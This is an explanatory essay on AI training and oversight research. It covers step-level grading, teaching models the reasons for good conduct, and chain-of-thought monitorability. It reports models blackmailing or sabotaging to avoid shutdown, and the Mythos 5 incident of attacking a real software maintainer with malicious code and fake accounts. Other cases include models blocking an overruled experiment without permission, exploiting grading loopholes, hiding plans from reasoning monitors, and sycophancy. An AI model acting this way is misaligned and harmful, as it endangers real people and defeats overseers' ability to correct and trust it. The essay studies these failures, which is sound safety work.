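Even a careful marker can blame the wrong step. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that a mistake may look reasonable until its consequences appear. A model might assume that a price is per pack, which seems fine until a later step requires half a pack. A marker that reads forward and stops at the first suspicious line will blame that later step instead of the assumption. Wang and colleagues prove that a marker can't always detect such a mistake early if it checks each step only against what came before. Their method also checks whether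 each step supports the next one.

### When outcome feedback is enough

Step labels may be less necessary than their advantages suggest. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that, under certain conditions, learning from a single overall score is not fundamentally harder than learning from a score for each step. They showed that step scores can be estimated from overall scores, with an error in the predicted total reward of at most about

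H^1.5 × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of scored solutions, |R| is the number of possible reward functions under consideration, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage and is large if the model being trained often takes steps that were rare in the scored solutions. Other things being equal, halving the error takes four times as many solutions, and keeping the same error with twice as many steps takes eight times as many. These are large increases, but a requirement that grew exponentially with length would be far worse.

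The proof assumes that the overall score is the sum of the true step scores. Checking the final answer breaks this assumption if the developer cares about sound reasoning, because the melon solution gets full marks despite a bad step. The coverage condition also matters in practice, because the faulty rule would go undetected on any number of problems with two crates of two melons, but a single problem with three crates would expose it.

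Jia and colleagues warn that when steps are labeled automatically, rewarding a step for the chance of success after it can produce a worse model than necessary. They advise that it is safer to reward a step for how much it raises that chance compared with what the model would typically do at that point.

### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

Human raters disagree most about correct answers with subtle faults, so Puduppully and colleagues used problems whose reasoning a program could check. The problems come from iGSM, a synthetic benchmark, and resemble school mathematics. One describes the manatees in a salt marsh and the organs in each manatee, then asks how many organs the marsh has. Every problem comes with a record of which quantities depend on which others.

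The researchers trained a small model, with 124 million parameters, only on valid solutions with no unnecessary steps. The training problems needed at most 15 operations. They then tested the model on 4,096 new problems at each of several difficulty levels. The program checked that each step used the right quantities, that the arithmetic was correct, and that the solution ended with the quantity in the question.

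| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with invalid reasoning | Main fault: wrong quantity in a step | Main fault: unreadable solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 20 of 4,047 (0.5%) | 19 | 1 |
| 20 | 83.3% | 256 of 3,410 (7.5%) | 197 | 54 |
| 23 | 58.0% | 750 of 2,376 (31.6%) | 377 | 352 |

The most common fault in the invalid solutions was a step that used the wrong quantity, and none failed because of an arithmetic error. For example, a model might add the number of manatees where it should add the number of salivary glands. If both numbers are 21, the answer is still right. A rater who checked only the sums would approve the step, because seeing the mistake requires comparing the step with the problem.

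Nearly half of the solutions behind the 31.6% figure were unreadable to the program, and the remaining 398 make up about 17% of the correct answers. The benchmark also makes lucky answers more likely, because its numbers run only from 0 to 22 and always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time. The model is tiny by current standards, and Puduppully and colleagues say their rates can't be applied directly to leading models. The trend is more informative than the rates. A correct answer almost guaranteed valid reasoning on familiar problems but not on longer ones, even though the model's training data contained no invalid solutions.

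Other experiments tested how much the written reasoning had to make sense. The researchers trained one model on problems paired with solutions to unrelated ones. It answered 81.7% of problems of familiar length correctly without ever writing a valid solution. A model that wrote no reasoning scored 87.6%, so the irrelevant text probably did not help.

Scrambling the opening tenth of each training solution gave a stronger result. The resulting model correctly answered 83.9% of problems with 20 operations, about the same as the model trained on intact solutions (83.3%) and far more than the one without reasoning (18.0%). None of its solutions passed the checker, as expected with a scrambled opening, but most of the text was still intact and evidently helped the model. Written steps can therefore help a model reach an answer without forming a valid argument for it.

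In training, the question always asked for the last quantity in a chain of calculations. In the experiment closest to rote compliance, the researchers kept the text of each problem but asked about an earlier quantity. The model usually answered correctly, but it did unnecessary calculations more often. Among correct answers to problems with 20 operations, the share with such calculations rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant facts. Between 89% and 97% of the unneeded quantities led towards the answer to the original question. The model seems to have partly learned to calculate what problems of this kind usually ask for. Every step could be correct, so step labels alone would not reveal the habit.

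### Steps without an agreed answer

A step label shows whether a step is correct, but not whether the model used it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning need not represent a model's internal process, and say that most of the reasoning may happen inside the network. Jia and Mu tested a model that usually ignored errors in its own working. Better step labels would not make such a model's answers depend on its steps. Grading a model's private reasoning can also change what the model writes there.

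The case for process supervision is stronger when no step has an agreed answer, but the method is also harder to apply. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. Moral advice has no such measure. If developers rewarded a model for the daughter's satisfaction a month later, it might learn to tell her what she wants to hear, or to steer her towards wishes that are easier to satisfy. Judging each piece of advice on its merits reduces that incentive. But DeepSeek's objections also apply fully, because raters would have to agree on what counts as a step and whether it is right.

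Some steps in an answer to the daughter are still easy to mark. A rater can check whether people with early dementia can usually make many of their own decisions, and whether the phone can block unknown callers. But the rater has no answer key for how much privacy the mother should give up for protection against fraud.

The scoring rules for mathematics would also need to change for moral advice. A proof usually fails at its first mistake, so it makes sense to stop marking there and multiply the step scores. Moral advice often rests on several separate considerations, so a mistake about call blocking doesn't undermine the point about the mother's capacity. Multiplying the scores would penalise the whole answer for that mistake, and would also score a reply that raised six reasonable considerations lower than one that raised two.

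The neutral label in PRM800K might be more useful. Raters could give it to steps that are reasonable but open to dispute, and developers could decide later how to treat them. But even in mathematics, its meaning was unsettled. Lightman and colleagues describe neutral steps in one place as ambiguous, and in another as correct steps that make no progress towards the solution. Raters would need a clearer definition for moral reasoning, because many of the most important steps would get this label.

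## Training a model on the reasons for good conduct

Since raters can rarely grade moral advice step by step, a developer can instead train a model on good answers that include the reasons for them. If the reasons help, the model should behave better in unfamiliar situations than one trained only on the right conduct. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

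### Good conduct with and without reasons

In the tests, a model works on its own in a fictional organisation and can reach a goal or avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time, averaged over the three kinds of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in the model's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and did not cover cases where a model acts through software tools.

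In their first attempt, the researchers had Claude respond to situations built like the tests, used an automated judge to discard any response that included misconduct, and trained the model on about 10,000 of the rest. Every example showed an AI declining an opportunity for misconduct very similar to those in the tests, but the misconduct rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

Next, the researchers changed how Claude wrote the examples. The most effective version added an instruction to think carefully about the role of AI agents, reject deception, and object openly to unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. The researchers deleted this instruction before training, so the training data contained only the situations and the improved responses. The new responses discussed ethics more, and training on them cut misconduct to about 3%.

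The two sets of examples differed less than you would expect from those numbers. In a published response written without the instruction, an AI that inspects ships refuses to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity. In one written with the instruction, an AI that could falsify performance data explains why this would be dishonest, calls the performance measure unfair, and plans to raise the problem through proper channels. Both AIs refuse and give a reason, but the second says much more about its obligations.

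"Reasoning" here means the explanation a user can read. The researchers turned off the model's private reasoning in all of these datasets. Their result therefore concerns the quality of the arguments in the training examples and doesn't show that the trained model's own explanations are faithful.

The choice of judge also mattered. When the researchers selected examples with the reward model that Anthropic then used for training on human feedback, the results were even worse than with the automated judge. They think this reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in such situations. But the automated judge only had to check whether the AI had misbehaved, while the reward model scored the whole response. The comparison therefore doesn't show that automated judges are better than human raters, but it is a reason to be wary of relying on a general reward model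 to pick out good conduct in unfamiliar situations.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Because these examples closely resembled the tests, the researchers also built a dataset in which a user faces the dilemma and asks the model for advice. In one randomly chosen example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. Attackers are exploiting the wait for approval, but an automated response once cut off power to 47,000 customers. Claude declines to recommend a number, since it doesn't know the grid well enough and the decision belongs to the people responsible for it. It suggests finding out what caused the earlier blackout and allowing immediate automatic responses only when they are low-impact and easy to reverse.

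Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like examples with ethical reasoning.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Test-like situations, good conduct | About 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like situations, more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Test-like situations, more ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
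| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* says that the advice reduced misconduct to zero, but the later comparisons imply a rate of about 1%.

To make the advice dataset, Claude wrote a question based on part of its constitution, then revised it. Next, it drafted an answer with instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, it reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that part more closely. Misconduct was 2% without the question revision, which is within the margin of error, but 19% without the final rewrite, barely better than with no additional training.

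The advice differs from the tests in form, but the two are related. Before Claude wrote any questions, the researchers gave it a summary of the behaviour that worried them, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked which principles were relevant. The power grid example is also about how much an automated system should do without human approval. Some of the dataset's efficiency may come from choosing the right principles to teach.

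### Why held-out tests matter

A good test score is weak evidence when the training examples resemble the test. Suppose a developer trained a model on thousands of variations of the daughter's question about her mother's messages, then tested it on another variation. A perfect score could mean that the model respects the mother's choices, or that it refuses anything to do with another person's phone. A held-out question about secretly opening the mother's post would help distinguish between these explanations.

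Kutasov and colleagues therefore also used an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on test-like situations lowered misconduct in the tests but not in the audit. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much overall. The model trained on advice did best overall in the audit.

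Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar weakness. Anthropic trained it on test-like situations, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations very different from those, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on such examples. These models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Newer tests have found problems in the later models too. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed it in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to train away a model's ability to report on its internal states. The agent running the experiment had objected and been overruled. Opus 4.5 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.7 did so in 2 of 20, though both told the team what they had done.

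A model that has learned to act on ethical reasons might also do so when the decision belongs to someone else. But training on reasons is probably not the main cause of the interventions in this scenario, because models from other developers intervened too, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often did so secretly. The researchers had also refined the scenario partly by testing it on Opus 4.5, which may have made that model intervene more often.

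### Were the reasons responsible?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the examples matter more than the actions. The number of examples doesn't explain their results, which were similar in a partial repeat with 8,000 examples from each dataset. But besides the reasons, the final rewrite could have changed the recommendation, the tone, the amount of detail and how well the answer fitted the user's situation. In the test-like examples, the added instruction likewise promoted honesty and deference to humans as well as careful thought.

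Training on the answers that skipped the final rewrite achieved almost nothing, even though Claude had written them under an instruction to follow the constitution and many probably already contained ethical reasons. If the reasons made the difference, their quality must have mattered, and the study doesn't identify what made them good.

A stricter experiment would keep the recommendation the same and vary only the reasons given with it. One version of each answer would contain the recommendation alone, a second would add the reasons for it, and a third would add equally polished reasons from a different case. If the mismatched reasons improved the model's conduct as much as the right ones, the model would be learning to sound thoughtful, and its better conduct would need another explanation.

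The main comparison also comes from a single developer. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods may depend on details of Anthropic's training that they haven't documented, and that they have no systematic evidence about how the methods work as models grow.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since adapted the approach for Gemini 3 Flash. Training on conversations that displayed desirable traits produced mild to significant improvements on all four of the team's held-out safety tests. In one of these, the model plays a therapist whose client tries to get it to endorse a delusion. The team thought critiquing and rewriting the examples was the most important stage to get right. However, it did not compare answers with and without reasons, and its advice on rewriting came more from experience than from controlled experiments.

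The project also produced a clear case of rote compliance. The team trained Gemini on examples of asking for clarification when a request was vague. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable on its own, so a rater who checked them one by one would have had no reason to object. The team later built a tool that searches a whole dataset for such patterns.

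### Reasons taught before the examples

An experiment with cheese gives cleaner evidence that reasons matter, because the examples of conduct stayed the same. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a training stage between a model's initial training on text and its training on example conversations. In this stage, the model reads synthetic documents about how it should behave and why.

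The researchers wrote two specifications with the same cheese preferences, one basing them on a liking for affordable things and the other on a liking for American things. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about one specification, then trained both on the same conversations, in which the model said, for example, that it preferred cream cheese to Brie.

The copies then behaved differently on subjects that the conversations had not covered. The model trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The one trained on documents about American culture took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations generalised less well, so the documents don't account for the whole effect.

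Approving the response "Please don't read her messages in secret" could likewise teach a model to respect the mother's ability to decide, or to protect its developer from complaints. The cheese experiment suggests that a developer can influence which lesson the model learns by teaching the reason first. But the documents stated the reasons outright, and the model only had to apply one value at a time, while the daughter's question requires weighing several.

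Li and colleagues also tried the method on misconduct by AI agents. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced, and can leak information or endanger an employee to prevent this. The training documents explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. Training on these documents and then on example conversations reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on example conversations with written reasoning, a method based on the first stage of deliberative alignment, reduced it only to 48% and 14%, respectively.

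The advantage can disappear with enough examples. When the researchers used as many as 80,000 conversations, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misconduct with or without the documents, as long as the conversations included written reasoning. The test was then too easy to show whether the documents still helped.

In another experiment, the researchers compared three specifications that shared five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one split them into many narrower rules. Both longer versions reduced misconduct, but the reasons did more to stop the models from twisting a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with the narrower rules and 2% with the reasons. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

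These results don't come from an independent laboratory. Li and Wichers worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Kutasov was one of their advisers.

### Memorising and internalising

A model trained on documents about good values may learn to recite them without acting on them. Kutasov and colleagues examined this risk after training models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate improved most, and fell from 65% to 19% even though the stories were not about blackmail.

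To test whether the models had only memorised the constitution, the researchers compared several models trained on different sets of documents. Those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and committed less blackmail. The researchers conclude that the models had partly internalised the content. But the models had been trained on different amounts of text, and more training could have improved recall and conduct separately. Elsewhere, the researchers report that reinforcement learning improved recall without improving the open-ended answers.

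Google DeepMind's team also found that "Knowledge doesn't always mean internalization." After reading about the desired traits, its early models could list them but did not reliably show them in conversation. The team spent many weeks on this kind of training before it worked.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that models answered questions about values differently when asked "what does Claude think" instead of "what do you think". The gap remained after the models had trained on good answers in conversation, and Claude Opus 4.5 had it too. The researchers take this to mean that the model does not fully identify with Claude. This fits an earlier result, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

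A developer who checks a model's values by asking about them should therefore vary the wording. A model might say that Claude would respect the mother's choices, but answer differently when asked for its own view. Neither answer would establish what the model would do if it had access to her phone.

Later training can also weaken what a model has learned. In Anthropic's experiments, the benefits of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training was aimed at preventing harm. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the advantage of documents that taught compassion for animals disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples.

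OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a similar loss on a larger scale. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing good actions and another on 230,000 about AIs choosing bad ones. A third copy was trained on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and general reasoning, with no safety training. The models differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but their average scores did not differ significantly in more realistic tests of agents. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about bad actions scored highest.

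OpenAI's documents described fictional AIs and often gave the reasons for their choices. They did not explain the model's own specification, and OpenAI did not follow them with examples of good conduct. Li and colleagues found that documents worked much less well without such examples, so the two studies are compatible. Training on documents that give good reasons does not seem to be enough without examples of acting on them.

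### Calling an act harmful and doing it

A model can recognise that an act is wrong and still do it. In a sample response from Anthropic's blackmail test, an AI writes that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and then argues that the stakes justify it.

In July 2026, a later model, Claude Mythos 5, targeted real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), though it harmed nobody. The institute had asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had left the model's internet access on. Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), in the most severe case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)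 reports that unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations in 9 of the 43 runs.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation without internet access. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the attack.

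The reasons against the attack affected Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. With about four additions, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When it continued the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. It usually obeyed an order to stop, even though it had ignored the facts that made the order necessary.

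Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they said attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

Some of the gap may arise because a direct question draws the model's attention to harm it would otherwise overlook. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of runs with an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they had no access to the details of that training.

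The researchers also found signs of motivated reasoning, in which the desired conclusion shapes how the model reads the evidence. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many real programmers use such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real.

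The incident doesn't show that training on reasons is useless. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, so Mythos 5 probably received some version of them, but nobody has tested a copy trained without them. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model to advise people changed how it acted, but a developer can't assume this will happen. A model that advises the daughter well might still read her mother's messages if it had access to the phone and were asked to stop the fraud, and only a test of its actions would reveal this.

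In a set of 100 simulated scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Among newer Claude models, Mythos 5.1 tried in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models also raised the possibility that someone might be testing their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

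Bad reasons can also mislead a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought. In a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning made the actions look acceptable.

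## Rewarding the reasoning text itself

Raters can score a chain of thought as well as an answer, and a developer could use those scores as a reward. This might directly discourage bad reasoning, such as the arguments that led Claude Mythos 5 to conclude that a real programmer was simulated. But a model may instead learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader while making decisions the same way as before. Researchers have found that penalising visible plans to misbehave can teach a model to hide the plans and still misbehave.

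Many developers therefore avoid rewarding private reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, repeats the company's commitment not to directly optimise its frontier models' chains of thought. Anthropic says it does not generally train models in ways that directly encourage their reasoning to look a particular way.

Rewarding the reasoning text puts monitorability at risk, which is how well an overseer can predict a model's conduct from its chain of thought. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. A chain of thought that mentions the opinion of the daughter's brother might help an overseer predict the advice, even if it misstates how much his opinion mattered.

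OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of monitorability. In almost every setting, a monitor did much better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and answers. Scruples, a test of sycophancy, was an exception, with very low monitorability. Two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs barely changed monitorability overall.

Training on answers alone can increase monitorability, though Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that this depends heavily on the training data. They attribute the gains mainly to more predictable responses and closer attention to the prompt. The models did not depend more on their written reasoning after training, so a chain of thought can become more useful to an overseer without becoming more important to the answer.

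### Aligned, orthogonal and in conflict

Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, propose a way to predict when a reward on reasoning will damage monitorability. They distinguish two kinds of reward. A reward on the output depends only on the final answer, so it shapes the computation that produces it. A reward on the text depends only on the words in the chain of thought, so it shapes what the model writes. Monitorability is at risk when no text can both earn a high reward and describe the computation that the answer requires.

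In one of their tasks, a model had to track a series of coin flips and report the final state. The output reward encouraged it to track the flips correctly. When the researchers also penalised long reasoning, the model began to abbreviate, and a reader could no longer tell for certain what it was reasoning about. The two rewards conflicted because the model still had to track the flips but could not describe them clearly in so few words.

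A reward for writing in capital letters would be orthogonal to the output reward, since a model can track coin flips just as openly in capitals. A reward for correct steps would be aligned with the output reward, because writing those steps leads the model to do the work needed to reach the answer. Step rewards in mathematics are meant to have this effect.

The researchers classified pairs of rewards before training and tested the predictions on the coin-flip task and a coding task. Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were orthogonal or aligned. Models also found it much harder to learn from conflicting rewards, which may explain why some earlier experiments produced no concealment.

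Two tasks are a narrow basis for a general rule. The scheme also assumes that a model's reasoning is already transparent and that the important computation happens in that reasoning. The second assumption may not hold for safety refusals, because Ri and colleagues could often predict them from the first token of the reasoning.

Newer models may also be better able to satisfy conflicting rewards. In OpenAI's March 2026 tests, none of 13 models followed instructions about the form of their reasoning more than 15.4% of the time. By September, according to Forkast, the rate was 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast links Astra's less legible reasoning to a change in architecture, so better control over the text may not be why Astra is harder to monitor. But a model with more control over its reasoning text is presumably better able to write what a grader rewards. OpenAI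 found that models of Astra's class could evade monitors of their reasoning in adversarial tests, mostly ones that instructed them to do so.

### A reward for looking thoughtful

A developer might reward private reasoning for signs of deliberation, such as raising objections and naming what each person stands to lose. Kaufmann and colleagues' scheme suggests that the effect would depend on how the model makes its decisions.

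If a model's advice to the daughter really depends on her mother's remaining capacity, an honest account of its reasoning will already look thoughtful. The reward on the reasoning text is then orthogonal to the output reward, and the main risk is that the model pads its reasoning.

If a model refuses every request about another person's phone, an honest account of its reasoning would be one line: "The messages belong to someone else, so refuse." The grader would give that line a lower score, while the output reward would still favour the refusal, which is correct in the daughter's case. If the grader accepted the line with some reflections added, the rewards would still be orthogonal. But if it penalised any admission that the model was following a fixed rule, the model could earn both rewards only by making up deliberation that never happened. The rewards would then be in conflict for the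 kind of model the developer hoped to improve.

To align the rewards, the developer would also have to change the output reward by adding cases where the mother had asked for help. Working out whose decision it was would then help the model answer correctly. The grader would also have to check whether the reasoning was right, because the model could earn a reward for sounding careful without working out whose decision it was.

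### Graders that saw private reasoning by accident

Developers have also rewarded private reasoning by mistake. In 2026, OpenAI discovered that automated graders had seen the chains of thought of several released models during reinforcement learning. It shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Redwood's published assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

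OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have done substantial damage. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found the same monitorability score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The reviewer mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the error would otherwise have added. But a small effect could have escaped both checks. For example, a model might mention a worrying goal in one of every thousand affected attempts, receive a lower score each time, and learn to stop mentioning it. The monitorability score would not change, and the developer would lose evidence of the goal. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed something like this.

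In that scenario, the penalty would reach about 15 attempts in a million (1.5% × 0.1%). The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error, which makes the scenario look more likely than it should. Its broader point still holds, because leading models get so much training that even a tiny fraction of it may exceed what most experiments on concealment have used. OpenAI did run experiments with more affected examples than the released models had, in all but one case. But these tested properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and training might affect a rare admission differently.

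Anthropic's error affected more of the training. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company disclosed that a technical fault had exposed chains of thought to the code that calculates rewards in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, and in some cases to preference models as well. The fault affected only tasks involving computer interfaces, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It was also present in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

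Anthropic does not know whether the fault significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test of that ability, the model completed a hidden task undetected in about 3.8% of runs with long chains of thought, while earlier models almost never did. The report doesn't establish that the fault caused the increase. In another test, paraphrasing the model's reasoning did not hurt its performance in mathematics, which is evidence that its reasoning in that subject doesn't rely on a private code.

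Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that a separate error had already exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought. It argues that checking 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the larger fault. If 8% of examples were affected, a random sample of 100 would miss them all about once in 4,000 tries. Developers could also change only the reasoning in a finished attempt and check whether the reward changes.

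Neither accident is a good test of deliberately rewarding reasoning. The graders were scoring the work and had not been told to reward thoughtful text, and on most tasks an honest chain of thought probably didn't lower a model's score. The results therefore suggest that brief, weak exposure doesn't necessarily ruin monitorability, but they provide little reassurance about a strong reward that favours a particular kind of reasoning.

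### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Some researchers want to reward private reasoning for being informative. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), the reward depends on how much a chain of thought helps predict the answer that follows it. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt earns approximately

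reward = log P(answer | its own reasoning) − log [average P(answer | each of the 16 chains of thought)]

P is the probability that the model assigns to the answer. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and an average of 0.2 across all 16 chains of thought, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39 before scaling. If the model would refuse the daughter whatever it had written, the verdict is equally likely after every chain of thought, so the reward is zero.

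Decorative reasoning therefore gets no credit from this reward unless it predicts the answer. But a model that rightly gives the daughter the same advice every time also gets no credit for that advice, while a model whose advice varies with its reasoning can get more. That could be a problem for moral questions, where users should be able to expect consistent advice.

The researchers tested the reward on Python programming, mathematics and translating theorems into formal language. Each task had a loophole that let a model pass an automatic check without doing the work properly. In mathematics and theorem translation, models learned to exploit the loophole while writing reasoning that looked genuine, even when nobody graded that reasoning. Adding a reward for satisfying a monitor made the concealment worse on all three tasks. When the researchers also rewarded informative reasoning, monitors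 stayed accurate and the models exploited the loopholes less, although they still did so to some extent in theorem translation.

Another automated judge scored how completely the final models' reasoning covered what was needed to reach the answer, from 0 to 4:

| What training rewarded | Programming | Mathematics | Formal translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the check | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Passing the check and satisfying the monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
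| Both, plus informative reasoning | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

In mathematics, reasoning that misled the monitor scored almost as well (3.27) as reasoning that informed it (3.33), so a rater looking for complete, careful reasoning would have had little reason to prefer the honest version.

Models can also try to exploit the reward for informative reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the model's answer predictable, the share of its chains of thought that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. They report that deliberate gaming was rare and made no meaningful difference to the measured information, but the increase in repetition shows how readily a model can adapt its reasoning text to a known reward.

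Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead rewarded reasoning that helped another model predict what the first model would answer if the question changed. For instance, the original question might include the user's opinion and the changed version omit it. The reasoning had to cite the opinion as an influence if it had changed the answer, and only then. The researchers rewrote chains of thought that failed the test and trained the model on the successful versions.

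On one set of logic questions, a monitor went from detecting 12% of influential cues to detecting 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Gains were also large on two sets of ethical questions. They were only about two percentage points when the question was varied more generally, such as by asking about a different object. On everyday moral judgements, even that small gain came from changes in the answers, and the reasoning became no more informative.

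The training also worked poorly for cues that argued against an answer. A combined score for detecting influence and avoiding false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. This matters for moral advice, where many considerations are reasons not to do something.

In one example, a woman had eaten a doughnut her husband was saving. She asked whether this was morally unacceptable and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with her and called the matter minor. After training, it reasoned that the act was inconsiderate and that people would typically judge it unacceptable. It then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and gave the same answer as before. The reasoning was more faithful, but the model was just as sycophantic. Hase and Potts designed their method to reward a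 model for revealing what influenced it, whether or not the influence was a good reason.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to train models to disclose influences. One gave a reward of 4 when a model's answer followed a cue and its reasoning credited the cue, −2 when only one of these happened, and 0 when neither did. Some cues encouraged deception or deliberate mistakes, so a model that openly gave in could get 4, while an honest model that ignored the pressure got 0. With the daughter's question, the same reward would favour a model that gave in to her brother and admitted it over one that kept to its own view of her mother's capacity.

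The study also shows how uncertain a measured gain in monitorability can be. Let p₀ and p₁ be the rates of the encouraged answer without and with the cue. At least a fraction R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ of the encouraged answers given with the cue must have been caused by it. If a monitor flags a fraction T of those answers, its detection rate for the ones the cue caused lies between

max(0, (T + R − 1) / R) and min(1, T / R)

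Suppose a model advises the daughter to read the messages in 20% of attempts without her brother's opinion and 50% of attempts with it, so R is 0.6. If a monitor detects his influence in 70% of the answers that favour reading when his opinion is included, it has caught between 50% and 100% of the answers his opinion caused. Running more attempts would not narrow this range.

Fu and colleagues tested their three methods on three models, with three monitors each. A score based on the upper limit improved in all 27 combinations, and one based on the lower limit improved in 26. The gains ranged from almost nothing to about 30 points out of 100. They caution that these scores do not prove the reasoning is more faithful, and they did not test models that were trying to evade a monitor.

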